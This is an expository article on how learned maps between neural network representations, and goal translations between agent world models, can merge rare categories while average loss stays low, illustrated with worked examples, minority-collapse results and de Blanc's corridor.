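# Rare Categories Merged by Learned Maps Between Representations, and Why Average Loss Does Not Show It

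## What is a map between representations, and what does its loss average over?

A representation map is a function, usually learned from examples, that translates one system's internal description of an input into the form another system uses. Most research on these maps concerns artificial neural networks, which compute their output in steps called layers. The first layer turns the input, such as the pixels of an image, into a list of numbers, the next layer turns that list into another, and the last list is the output, such as a score for each possible label. The numbers a layer produces for an input are called its activations, and together they form a vector that is the network's representation of the input at that layer. *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) treats a representation as a function from an image to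 a vector and asks when two such functions capture the same information.

You cannot answer that by comparing the numbers directly, because training starts from random values, and two networks of identical design that learn the same task from different starts usually end up with different numbers in different places. In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this in a simulated self-driving system. They replaced the perception network, which processes camera and laser data, with one of the same design trained from another random start, and left the driving policy, which chooses the car's actions, unchanged. The driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for unsafe behaviour, fell from 98.58 to 34.91. A linear map from the new network's activations to the old one's raised it to 96.00.

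Maps are commercially attractive because they can save hours of retraining. When the update also changed the sensors from four cameras to six, retraining everything downstream took 22.18 hours and scored 97.56, while a slightly richer map took 0.91 hours and scored 91.19.

### The joined network

Researchers call the procedure stitching. They cut two trained networks, each at a chosen layer, keep the first part of one and the last part of the other, and put a small trainable layer in between. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, call the network that supplies the activations the sender and the one that takes over the receiver. Write $S(x)$ for the sender's activations on an input $x$, $T$ for the map, and $R$ for the receiver's remaining layers. The joined network computes

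$$R(T(S(x))),$$

or $R \circ T \circ S$ for short. The receiver's own first layers drop out of this, but they still serve as a reference. Let $R_0(x)$ be the activations that they would have supplied, so that $R(R_0(x))$ is the output of the receiver's original, uncut network. Training adjusts only $T$, while $S$ and $R$ stay frozen.

The map is normally affine, meaning that it multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant vector: $T(z) = Az + b$. In convolutional image networks, the same map acts at every position in the image. In transformers, which process their input as a sequence of small pieces called tokens, it acts on every token.

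$T$ is kept simple because a powerful map could learn the task by itself, and we would then learn nothing about the sender from the result. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, checked for this by using an untrained, random network as the sender. The joined network did badly, as it should, especially when the cut was deep in the network. They also defined the usual measure of success, the stitching penalty, which is the lowest loss that any allowed map can reach minus the loss of the receiver's original network. If the loss is classification error, a penalty of 3% means that replacing the receiver's first layers lowers accuracy by at most three points.

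### Three objectives, one kind of average

What $T$ becomes depends on the objective that training minimises. The literature has mostly used three, which Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, set side by side. In the first, the joined network should give the true label $y$:

$$\min_T \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,\ell\big(R(T(S(x))),\, y\big)\big].$$

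Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, which grows as the network assigns less probability to the target answer. In the second, the receiver's original output takes the label's place, so that the joined network learns to copy the receiver, mistakes included:

$$\min_T \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,\ell\big(R(T(S(x))),\, R(R_0(x))\big)\big].$$

The third stops at the join and never looks at the output. It asks only that the mapped activations lie close to the receiver's own:

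$$\min_T \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,\big\| T(S(x)) - R_0(x) \big\|\,\big].$$

Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, introduced the names still used for these losses, calling the first two task loss matching and the third direct matching. They tried both kinds of target for task loss matching and found the results so highly correlated that the choice made no difference to their main observations, but Athanasiadis and colleagues report that the two can behave differently. For direct matching with squared distances and an affine map, a formula (ordinary least squares) gives the best $T$ without step-by-step training. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, computed this $T$ from 100 images and also used it as the starting point for task loss matching.

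The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is the same in all three formulas. It stands for the expectation: the average over inputs drawn from the data. Divide the inputs into categories, let $p_c$ be the fraction of inputs in category $c$, and let $L_c(T)$ be the average loss of the map on that category alone. Then, whichever objective is in use,

$$L(T) = \sum_c p_c \, L_c(T).$$

Each category counts in proportion to how often it occurs. Nothing in the formula records how much depends on it.

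Suppose that one road image in 1,000 shows a hazard sign. The map's average loss on hazard-sign images then has a weight of 0.001 in its total loss. Li and colleagues' objective for their driving system is also an average. It is the expected difference between the actions the old policy takes with the old perception network and the actions it takes with the new one through $T$. They fitted their linear map to 2,048 pairs of activations. If hazard signs were equally rare in their data and the pairs were independent draws, we would expect about two pairs to show one, and there would be about a 13% chance that none did.

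They trained their richer map on a different target, using the old perception network's decoder and labels such as a segmented plan of the road seen from above, with the option of adding a direct-matching term. The loss did not include how the policy drives, which they measured only when they tested the result. The test was a single scenario, a right turn at a junction without signals followed by a merge into dense traffic, so a hazard sign could affect the driving score only if one stood on those routes. The map worked as they intended, but the averaging happens twice, once in training and once in the score.

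A category's share also depends on whether the target differs between that category and its neighbours. If the labels record only "sign", keeping hazard signs separate does not improve the first objective, however common they are.

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, proved the general version of this. If two representations are interchangeable for a detailed task, they are interchangeable for any coarser task derived from it, but the reverse need not hold. They then tested this on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs whose 100 classes fall into 20 broader groups, by keeping the networks fixed and scoring the same pairs on both sets of labels. Stitched accuracy relative to the receiver's own accuracy was consistently at least as high on the 20 groups as on the 100 classes, with rare exceptions that they attributed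 to training noise. A good score on coarse labels is therefore only an upper bound on the score for fine labels, which could still be very poor.

### Merged, erased and attenuated

In the hazard sign example, the sender is an updated perception network, and the receiver is a frozen driving policy that used to slow down for hazard signs but not for ordinary ones. Two categories are merged when the receiver can no longer distinguish them after mapping. Here, the policy takes the same range of actions when it receives mapped activations from a hazard sign as when it receives them from an ordinary sign, so the car does not slow down. In real networks, merging is a matter of degree. For example, the policy may still brake for large, well-lit hazard signs and miss the rest.

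The same question arises when an agent replaces its model of the world and must translate its goal into the new model's terms, a problem Peter de Blanc posed for utility functions. If the translation maps a rare situation to the same point as its common neighbours, the translated goal has to give them all the same value.

A merged pair can be in either of two conditions, which a toy example can distinguish. Suppose the sender's activation consists of two numbers. The first is the sharpness of the bend ahead, and the second is 1 if there is a hazard sign and 0 if not. The policy brakes whenever the second number exceeds 0.5.

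If $T$ multiplies the second number by zero, hazard-sign images and ordinary images have the same value there after the map. The difference is erased, meaning that nothing that reads the mapped activations can recover it. If $T$ multiplies the second number by 0.1 instead, hazard signs have the value 0.1 and everything else has 0. The policy still does not brake for either, so the categories are still merged, but a new classifier with its threshold at 0.05 would separate them perfectly. The difference is attenuated, meaning that it remains after the map but is too small to change what the frozen receiver does. Researchers look for attenuated differences with a probe, a simple classifier that they train to read one property from a representation.

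Real maps also mix features. If $T$ dropped the second number but added a tenth of it to the first, a gentle bend with a hazard sign would have the same output as a slightly sharper bend without one. The output would keep some information about the sign, but mixed with the sharpness of the bend.

Almudévar and Ortega's framework makes the distinction between erased and attenuated exact, though they do not use those words. Mutual information, written $I(Y;Z)$, measures how much knowing $Z$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$ when $Z$ can be read by any method. Usable information, an idea they take from earlier work, restricts the methods to a chosen family of predictors. It is the average loss of the family's best predictor of $Y$ without $Z$, minus the average loss of its best predictor of $Y$ from $Z$. Suppose $Y$ records whether a sign is a hazard sign or an ordinary one, and $Z$ is the mapped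 activation. The difference between the two kinds of sign is erased when the mutual information is zero. It is attenuated when the mutual information is above zero but the usable information is zero for a family that contains only the frozen receiver. If the family also includes a newly trained probe, the usable information in the same activation may be large.

### Where the difference can vanish

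There are three places to look for a lost distinction: the sender, the receiver and the map between them.

The sender may never have encoded the rare distinction. This is not necessarily a fault, since a good classifier is supposed to discard some differences. Lenc and Vedaldi give the example of viewpoint, which does not change the category of object in an image, and describe invariance to such changes as one of the aims of computer vision. Hernandez and colleagues set out the usual account, in which each successive layer loses some fine detail. On that account, a cut late in the sender is riskier for a rare distinction than an early one. They add that some networks may keep most of the detail through every layer, and their experiments on small image classifiers do not settle the matter.

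If the sender lacks the distinction, no map can supply it. $T$ is a function, so if two images have the same activation $S(x_1) = S(x_2)$, then $T(S(x_1)) = T(S(x_2))$, and the receiver gets the same input for both. The general statement is the data processing inequality, which Almudévar and Ortega apply to stitching:

$$I(Y;\, T(Z)) \le I(Y;\, Z).$$

Processing a representation can preserve or lose information about $Y$ but cannot add any, so neither a more complicated $T$ nor more training data helps. Training could shift every image towards the region where the policy brakes, but then the car would slow down for ordinary signs too.

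This conclusion needs two qualifications. First, the inequality covers everything in the activation that bears on the category, so a sender that did not encode the sign itself may still have encoded the traffic cones that often stand near one, and a map can use those. Second, two inputs rarely have exactly equal activations in practice. Athanasiadis and colleagues make "identically represented inputs" by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the sender's activation nearly matches that of a real image. An affine map can magnify a tiny but consistent difference between the two activations if the training objective rewards it.

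The receiver may also fail to react. One can check this by running its original network, $R(R_0(x))$, on hazard-sign images. If the original brakes and the joined network does not, the problem is in the activations that reach the receiver. If the original does not brake either, the policy never made the distinction, and the objectives lead to different results. The second objective asks for a copy of the receiver's behaviour, and a faithful copy will not brake. Under direct matching, if $R_0$ gives hazard signs and ordinary signs the same activations, carrying the sender's distinction across generally adds error, so the best map will tend to drop it. Only the first objective allows an improvement. If the labels separate the two kinds of sign, $T$ could map hazard-sign images to activations that already make the policy brake, such as those for a red light. Whether a receiver driven in this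 way still shows anything about similarity is a separate dispute, and Balogh and Jelasity are sceptical.

The remaining possibility is that the sender encodes the distinction and the receiver would react to it, but $T$ fails to carry it over. Bansal and colleagues count the ability to discard information as one of stitching's strengths. If someone pads a representation with 1,000 coordinates of random noise, a geometric measure of similarity drops, but a stitching layer can discard the noise and lose nothing. However, a coordinate counts as useless here if it does not lower the loss on the downstream task. Dropping a coordinate that matters for one image in 1,000 barely raises that loss, so $T$ can discard the hazard sign along with the noise.

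## How can the average loss stay low while a rare category is merged?

Group every input that is not a hazard sign under the label "common". The sum over categories then has only two terms:

$$L = (1-p)\,L_{\text{common}} + p\,L_{\text{rare}}.$$

With $p = 0.001$, a million road images include 1,000 hazard signs. Suppose one map leads the policy to act correctly on every common image but wrongly on every hazard sign, for 1,000 mistakes. Another map leads it to act correctly on every hazard sign but wrongly on one common image in 1,000, for 999 mistakes. Accuracy is about 99.9% with either map, so the average barely distinguishes them, even though the car slows down for hazard signs only with the second.

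A good average does guarantee something about the rare category, but usually very little. If no loss can be negative, leaving out the common term can only make the sum smaller, so $L \ge p\,L_{\text{rare}}$, and therefore

$$L_{\text{rare}} \le \frac{L}{p}.$$

At 99.9% accuracy the average error is 0.001, and the bound only limits the error rate on hazard signs to at most 1, which gives no information. To guarantee an error below 5% on hazard signs, the average error has to be below $0.05 \times 0.001 = 0.00005$, where 0.001 is the share of hazard signs in the data. That is an accuracy of 99.995%. The average alone can't give a tighter bound, because a map that makes all its mistakes on hazard signs meets this one exactly. A map that spreads its mistakes evenly can have the same average error, with an error rate of only 0.1% on hazard signs.

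The bound fails for the stitching penalty, which is a difference between two losses. Suppose hazard signs make up 0.1% of images. The receiver's original network classifies all of them correctly and misclassifies 1% of common images, while the joined network misclassifies every hazard sign but only 0.9% of common images. The overall error is 0.9990% for the original network and 0.9991% for the joined network, so the penalty is one extra mistake per million images.

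Cross-entropy behaves in a similar way. Imagine a classifier that has to say whether an image shows a hazard sign and cannot tell at all. Its best policy is to answer "0.1% likely" every time, which gives an average loss of

$$-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p) \approx 0.0079.$$

Perfect knowledge of the hazard sign can therefore reduce the average loss by at most 0.0079. The same calculation gives 0.69 for a distinction that splits the data in half, about 88 times as much.

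Test sets of ordinary size also make the failure hard to detect. We would expect about ten hazard signs among 10,000 images, and failing on all ten lowers accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. At 95% accuracy, the score varies by about 0.2 points between test sets of that size by chance alone.

### A least-squares map that loses the hazard sign

The average loss hides the damage but does not cause it. A map that keeps the hazard sign has a slightly lower average loss than one that drops it, so training would keep the sign if nothing penalized doing so. But the usual ways of fitting a map do penalize it, and almost any penalty outweighs such a small benefit.

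Suppose an affine map is trained by direct matching on activations with 101 coordinates. The sender's and receiver's activations are identical, so the ideal map copies its input. The first 100 coordinates vary independently, each with variance 1, in the same way for hazard signs and common images. The last coordinate is 3 for a hazard sign and 0 for everything else. The frozen policy brakes when that coordinate exceeds 1.5.

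A coordinate that equals $g$ with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise has variance $g^2p(1-p)$. Here that is $9 \times 0.000999 \approx 0.0090$ out of a total variance of 100.009, so the hazard sign accounts for about 0.009% of the variance the map has to reproduce.

Suppose the map has limited rank and can carry only 100 independent directions, either because it was built narrow to save parameters or because the sender's layer is narrow. Least squares keeps the directions with the most variance, so it drops the hazard-sign coordinate and fills it with the average value, 0.003, for every image, which erases the difference. The usual score for such a fit, $R^2$, is the share of variance that the map reproduces, and here it is 99.991%. The map would drop one of the common directions instead only if the hazard sign made up about 12.7% of the data, or if its gap were above 31 instead of 3.

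**A penalty on large weights.** Analysts often add a ridge penalty, which discourages large entries in the matrix $A$ and keeps the fit stable on small samples:

$$\min_A \; \mathbb{E}\,\|Az-y\|^2 + \lambda\|A\|^2,$$

where $z$ and $y$ are the sender's and receiver's activations with their averages subtracted. The coordinates are uncorrelated, so the problem splits into one small problem for each. For a coordinate with variance $v$, the map picks the factor $a$ that minimises $v(1-a)^2+\lambda a^2$, and the answer is

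$$a=\frac{v}{v+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the common coordinates keep 91% of their size. The hazard-sign coordinate keeps $0.0090/0.1090$, or about 8%, so the gap shrinks from 3 to about 0.25. The policy's threshold is 1.5, so the car does not brake. This time the difference is only attenuated, since a probe with a threshold of 0.12 would still separate the two kinds of image perfectly. $R^2$ is 99.2%, and nearly all of the shortfall comes from the slight shrinkage of the common coordinates. The hazard sign accounts for less than 0.01 percentage points of it.

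The form of the penalty matters as well as its strength. Low-rank maps are usually a product of two matrices, $T = BA$, and weight decay (the standard penalty on large weights) then acts on both. The smallest penalty for an overall factor $s$ is $2\lambda s$, and minimising $v(1-s)^2+2\lambda s$ gives $s = 1-\lambda/v$ when $v > \lambda$ and $s = 0$ otherwise. At the same strength of 0.1, the map keeps 90% of the size of the common coordinates and removes the hazard sign completely.

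**Noise in the sender.** A rare category can be merged even without a penalty. Suppose a map is fitted by plain least squares with full rank and unlimited data, but the sender's reading of the last coordinate has random noise with a variance of 0.1. The sender still separates hazard signs from common images almost perfectly, since a cut-off at 1.5 would misplace about one image in a million. But the best affine factor is the covariance divided by the sender's variance, which is again $0.0090/(0.0090+0.1)$, so the gap is again 0.25. A larger factor would make the map more accurate on one image in 1,000 but pass more noise to the receiver on the other 999. A non-linear map could avoid this by writing 3 whenever the sender's value exceeds 1.5, but an affine map cannot.

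Stopping training early can leave a rare category merged, because gradient descent from zero learns each coordinate at a speed proportional to its variance. The map therefore learns the hazard-sign coordinate about 111 times more slowly than the others. When it has learned 99% of each common coordinate, it has learned 4% of the hazard-sign coordinate, and the gap is 0.12.

The example's assumptions favour merging. With full rank, no penalty, no noise and enough steps, the map copies the coordinate, and the gap stays at 3 however rare the sign is, as long as the sample contains at least one. If it contains none, the coordinate never varies, and a ridge fit gives it a weight of zero. With the ridge penalty at 0.1, the output crosses the policy's threshold once hazard signs make up about 1.1% of the data. Lowering the penalty below 0.009 instead would also take the output past the threshold.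 A policy with a threshold of 0.1 would have reacted to the sign in the original example.

This result depends mostly on the assumption that nothing else varies along the last coordinate. If common images also varied along it with a variance of 1, and that variation matched between sender and receiver, the ridge factor would be 0.91 and the gap 2.7. A rare category is therefore most at risk of being merged when nothing common varies along its direction.

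### The order in which a network learns distinctions

Networks trained on labels show the same delay. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small image network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. The network could separate the two large classes from each other by step 40 and large classes from small ones by step 150, but it didn't begin to tell the two small classes apart until step 183. When they weighted each example by the inverse of its class's frequency, the network learned these distinctions at a similar pace and had made clear progress on every class by step 70.

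Their explanation uses a simplified network in which the last layer's weights and the activations of every training example are free variables. In it, the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to a number (a singular value of the label matrix) that measures how much of the data the distinction accounts for. If large classes have $R$ times as many examples as small ones, the distinctions among large classes have values about $\sqrt{R}$ times larger, and the network learns them sooner by that factor. (Sparse autoencoders, which a later section covers, also tend to learn frequent features first.)

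The merging is temporary in this model, which has no weight decay, has enough dimensions for every class, and reaches the same final solution with or without reweighting. A network or map trained for long enough would then learn to distinguish its rare categories, unless something permanently prevented it.

### Minority collapse

Fang, He and colleagues (2021) showed in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* that weight decay can make a network permanently give several rare classes the same classifier.

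The last layer of a classification network holds one vector $w_k$ for each class $k$. The network scores class $k$ with the dot product $w_k \cdot h$, where $h$ is the activations of the layer before. When all classes have the same number of examples and training runs for long enough, all examples of a class end up with almost the same activations, and the class vectors spread out at equal angles, as far from one another as possible. Papyan, Han and Donoho named this pattern neural collapse. With ten classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class vectors is $-1/9$.

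To study what happens when the classes are unequal, Fang and colleagues kept only the top layer of the network and let the activations below it take any values within a limit on their size. Their Layer-Peeled Model is

$$\min_{W,H}\;\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k}\ell(Wh_{k,i},\,y_k)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \frac1K\sum_k\|w_k\|^2\le E_W,\qquad \frac1K\sum_k\frac1{n_k}\sum_i\|h_{k,i}\|^2\le E_H.$$

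Here $n_k$ is the number of examples in class $k$, $N$ is the total, and the two limits replace weight decay. The objective is an average over examples, as it is for the maps.

Fang and colleagues then gave some classes $R$ times as many examples as the others and solved the model numerically. As $R$ grows, the angles between the vectors of the small classes shrink, reaching zero at a finite threshold $R_0$. From then on the small classes share a single vector, and the network gives them all the same probability for any given input. It may still recognise that an image belongs to some small class but can only guess which. They call this minority collapse. Their proof covers only the limit in which $R$ goes to infinity, and the finite threshold came from the numerical solutions. Tighter limits on size lower this threshold.

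Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning*, traced the merging of small classes to the gradient on each class vector. The examples of a class pull its vector towards their activations, and the examples of every other class push it away from theirs. A small class has few examples, so nearly the whole dataset pushes its vector away. The vectors of two small classes therefore get almost the same push and very little pull, and they move in nearly the same direction.

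The prediction held in real networks. Fang and colleagues trained standard image classifiers (VGG and ResNet) on FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). Both datasets have ten classes, and some were cut to $1/R$ of their size. With seven large classes, the average cosine between the small-class vectors of a ResNet18 reached 1 at $R = 3{,}000$ on FashionMNIST and $R = 5{,}000$ on CIFAR-10. These imbalances are very extreme, leaving two training images per small class on FashionMNIST and one on CIFAR-10. The collapse came earlier with stronger weight decay, as the model predicts.

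Merging rare classes barely raises the training error. At $R = 1{,}000$ with seven large FashionMNIST classes, the three small classes hold 18 of the 42,018 training images, so a network that misclassified those 18 and nothing else would have a training error of 0.04%. Fang and colleagues compared networks that saw the same five or six images of each small class but different amounts of data for the large ones. The networks with 1,000 times more large-class data had lower test accuracy on the small classes, so adding common data was enough to cause the drop.

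### Oversampling

As a remedy, they tested repeating each small-class example $w_r$ times during training. In the Layer-Peeled Model, this is equivalent to having $w_r n_B$ examples in each small class instead of $n_B$, so setting $w_r = R$ balances the classes and restores equal angles between all class vectors. The table gives their test accuracies on FashionMNIST at $R = 1{,}000$, in per cent.

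| Network | Large classes | Small-class accuracy, before → after | Overall accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 3 | 15.29 → 41.13 | 40.10 → 58.25 |
| VGG11 | 5 | 20.30 → 57.22 | 57.61 → 76.17 |
| VGG11 | 7 | 17.00 → 30.50 | 69.09 → 73.37 |
| ResNet18 | 3 | 30.66 → 37.86 | 50.88 → 55.91 |
| ResNet18 | 5 | 34.26 → 53.46 | 64.89 → 74.56 |
| ResNet18 | 7 | 5.53 → 8.13 | 66.13 → 67.10 |

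The gains from oversampling are real but probably slightly overstated. Fang and colleagues report the best test result among rates of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and a rate of 1 means no oversampling, so this method could not show a loss. The rate of 1,000, which fully balances the classes, was never the best. Repeating six images a thousand times separates the vectors but gives the network little information about what else belongs to the class.

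The problem is visible in the overall column only because the FashionMNIST test set has equal numbers of every class. For the ResNet18 with seven large classes, accuracy on those classes works out to about 92%. If the test images had come in the same proportions as the training images, the overall score would also have been about 92%, despite the 5.53% accuracy on the small classes.

### What sets the threshold

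Between the ratio of several thousand in those experiments and an ordinary imbalanced dataset there is a large gap, and later theory explains what fills it. Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, replaced the limits on size with penalties, $\lambda_W$ on the class vectors and $\lambda_H$ on the activations, and found the exact threshold. With two class sizes, the small classes collapse when

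$$N\sqrt{\lambda_W\lambda_H} > \sqrt{n_B}.$$

The left side contains the total number of examples because the loss is an average. Each additional common example dilutes the rare ones, while the penalty stays as strong as before. Hong and Ling tested the formula on a ResNet18 with five large and five small CIFAR-10 classes. With 100 images per small class and $\sqrt{\lambda_W\lambda_H} = 0.005$, it predicts collapse once the large classes pass 300 images each, and the experiment matched this prediction. So under strong regularisation, a ratio of 3 to 1 is enough for collapse. The theory was less accurate for the collapse of all classes, which came earlier than predicted. The formula also suggests that one can oversample less, repeating rare examples just often enough to get past the threshold.

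*Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) finds the same inequality for squared loss, the loss in the least-squares example. The vector and activations of class $k$ shrink to zero when $N^2\lambda_W\lambda_H > n_k$, which is Hong and Ling's condition with both sides squared. This resembles the two-matrix map because class vectors and activations are also two factors of one product, each with its own penalty. When the layer has fewer dimensions than there are classes, the smallest classes are lost, as the hazard sign was under limited rank.

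Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues (2022) proved in *Imbalance Trouble* that imbalance alone does not cause minority collapse in this kind of model. At any finite imbalance, a small enough penalty prevents it. As the penalty approaches zero, all classes become separated by the same margin, although the vectors of large and small classes differ in length and angle. This is consistent with Hong and Ling's inequality. A small class has at least one example, so $\sqrt{n_B}$ is at least 1, and collapse cannot occur if the penalty keeps the left side of the inequality below 1. In the paper's experiments, however, real networks came less close to the predicted arrangement as the imbalance grew.

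The other necessary condition is that the loss is averaged over examples, which gives class $k$ weight $n_k/N$. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026; not the team that built the driving system) instead averaged the loss within each class and then across classes in *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario*, which gives every class weight $1/K$. They proved that this restores the symmetric arrangement at the minimum for any imbalance, provided that each class has at least one example. Classes without any examples end up with identical vectors. *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion by solving for the class weights that equalise the losses.

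Merging can also happen without a classifier layer. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar inputs similar representations and to keep dissimilar inputs apart, and later users build on those representations. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (Nguyen, Aeron and colleagues, 2026) analyzes data with one large class and several equally small ones. It proves that the best solution beyond a certain imbalance gives every example from every small class the same representation. For InfoNCE, a common contrastive loss, this is guaranteed once the large class makes up about 93% or 94% of the data, depending on how training picks the dissimilar examples, and merging may begin at a lower share. The proof assumes a network flexible enough to produce any representation, and real networks may stop short of the optimum.

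### When both networks are already frozen

The theory of minority collapse describes networks whose class vectors and activations adapt to each other during training, whereas a frozen receiver no longer adapts. Yang and colleagues analysed a closely related case, in which they fixed the class vectors at equal angles before training and let only the activations change. The rare classes then separated perfectly, whatever the imbalance, because each example's activation appears only in that example's term of the loss. The frequency of its class changes the weight of that term but not the position of its minimum.

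A map into a frozen receiver may still merge a rare category. In Yang and colleagues' model, each example's activation can vary independently, whereas a stitching layer applies one matrix to all examples. Changing that matrix to move the hazard signs also affects the common images, so the examples compete again. The least-squares example is therefore a better guide to maps than the threshold $R_0$. None of these studies trained a map between two frozen networks, and the theory does not establish how often real maps lose a rare class.

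Minority collapse applies directly to the two networks themselves, before they are joined. If the receiver's training merged the vectors of two rare classes, their scores are equal for every activation, apart from a constant bias, and no map can make the receiver's choice between them depend on the input. If the sender's training gave both classes the same activations at some layer, a map from that layer cannot tell them apart. A map from an earlier layer may still be able to, although Hong and Ling mention evidence that the related collapse of examples within a class begins a few layers before the last.

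Collapse within a class is a separate danger for categories without their own label. If hazard signs and ordinary signs share the label "sign", the theory predicts that their activations converge on the same point even when the classes are perfectly balanced. In practice, the collapse is much less complete. Hong and Ling saw strong collapse on training data, but they also cite work that did not find it on the test images of MNIST, FashionMNIST or CIFAR-10.

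Oversampling can also be used for maps, with similar limits. In the ridge example, repeating each hazard-sign pair 10 times raises the gap from 0.25 to 1.4, which is still too small for the policy to brake. Repeating each pair 100 times raises it to 2.6. The rank-100 map needs about 146 repetitions to keep the hazard sign, and it then drops one of the common directions, which holds 1% of the variance in the original data. In both cases someone has to know which pairs show a hazard sign.

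## When does merging a rare category change what a goal recommends?

A map that loses hazard signs does harm only if something downstream depends on them. For example, a policy that stops at every junction drives the same way without them. We need to know the goal, as well as how often the category occurs, to tell whether merging it matters.

Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, examined a case in which the goal itself has to be mapped, because programmers defined it in terms of the agent's model of the world and the agent later replaces that model with a more accurate one. In his example, an agent has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its goal defines through the movement of atoms. Atoms are not clearly defined objects in quantum physics, so an agent that adopts a quantum model has to translate its goal before it can plan. De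 Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the agent's model of its environment.

### Translating a goal between two models

De Blanc's method covers models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action, the model moves to a new state at random, and that state produces an observation. For each action $x$, column $j$ of the matrix $T^x$ gives the probability of moving from state $j$ to each state. The matrix $A$ gives the probability of each observation in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one, and both have the same actions and observations.

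The map $\varphi$ runs from the new model to the old one. For each new state it gives a probability distribution over old states, so it is a matrix with a row for each old state and a column for each new one. If the goal is a utility function $U$, which assigns a number to each old state, the translated goal is

$$(U\circ\varphi)(j)=\sum_i U(i)\,\varphi_{ij}.$$

Each new state gets the average utility of the old states to which it may correspond.

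To find $\varphi$, de Blanc looks for the map that comes closest to a perfect one-to-one match between the models. He adds a second map, $\varphi^{-1}$, from old states to new ones, which need not be an exact inverse, and asks that each model be able to simulate the other. You should be able to predict the result of an action in the new model by translating the state into the old model, applying the action there and translating the result back. He measures the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as the approximation gives less probability to what actually happens. If $D(P\,\|\,Q)$ is the sum of the divergences between matching columns, the two maps should minimise

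$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\|\varphi^{-1}T_0^x\varphi)+D(A_1\|A_0\varphi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\|\varphi T_1^x\varphi^{-1})+D(A_0\|A_1\varphi^{-1}).$$

(The terms with $A$ follow the paper's text. Its printed formula has an extra matrix in each of these terms, which makes the dimensions incompatible.) $U$ does not appear in the formula, so the same $\varphi$ translates every goal.

### The corridor

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. He searched for $\varphi$ by hill climbing, which repeatedly makes small changes that improve the score, and the table shows the result from the best of ten runs. Each column gives the probabilities that one new cell corresponds to each of the old cells.

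| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The new ends match the old ends, and the new middle cell (new cell 3) corresponds to either the old second or old third cell, each with probability about one half.

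De Blanc's agent wants to stand at the right end, so $U$ is 1 for the last old cell and 0 for the others. The translated goal gives 1 to the new right end and 0 to every other cell, as one would hope. He tried no other goal, but the matrix can translate any goal. If the agent wants to stand in the old second cell, the translated utilities are 1 for the new second cell and 0.503 for the middle cell. The 0.503 is not clearly a mistake, because the old goal does not determine the middle cell's utility, but it can affect behaviour. If only the final position counts and each step reduces utility by 0.6, an agent in the middle cell should stay there, since moving would gain only 0.497. This problem does not arise for a goal that gives both old inner cells utility 1, because the middle cell then gets $0.503+0.496=0.999$.

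In the published matrix, the round trip from the new model to the old and back, $\varphi^{-1}\varphi$, returns the middle cell to itself with probability only 0.276 and sends it to each of its neighbours with probability about 0.36. De Blanc describes this round trip as close to the identity, which understates how much of the middle cell the maps lose.

His criterion counts every state once. When the agent moves left from the middle cell, it arrives in the new second cell, but the simulation through the old model gives that result a probability of only 0.355. The penalty is $\ln(1/0.355)\approx 1.04$, whether the agent spends half its time in the middle cell or passes through it once.

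Learned models usually weight this loss by frequency. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard loss as the KL divergence averaged over the states and actions in the data. If the agent were in the middle cell 0.1% of the time, the loss of 1.04 there would add only about 0.001 to the average. Weighting states equally avoids this, but in a model with 10,000 states, each one is still a small part of the sum.

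### A corridor that floods

Weighting by frequency can change what a goal recommends, as in this invented example. The right end of the corridor sometimes floods, and both models have separate states for the dry and flooded right end. The goal gives 1 to the dry end, −1000 to the flooded end and 0 to every other cell. In the data used to fit $\varphi$, the right end was flooded 0.1% of the time. The fitted map sends both of the new model's right-end states to the old model's dry state, so the translated goal gives 1 to both.

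If the right end is flooded a fraction $p$ of the time, the true average utility of standing there is

$$(1-p)\cdot 1+p\cdot(-1000)=1-1001p.$$

At $p=0.001$ the true value is −0.001, so the agent would do slightly better anywhere else. At $p=0.1$ it is −99.1. The translated goal still gives 1 in both cases.

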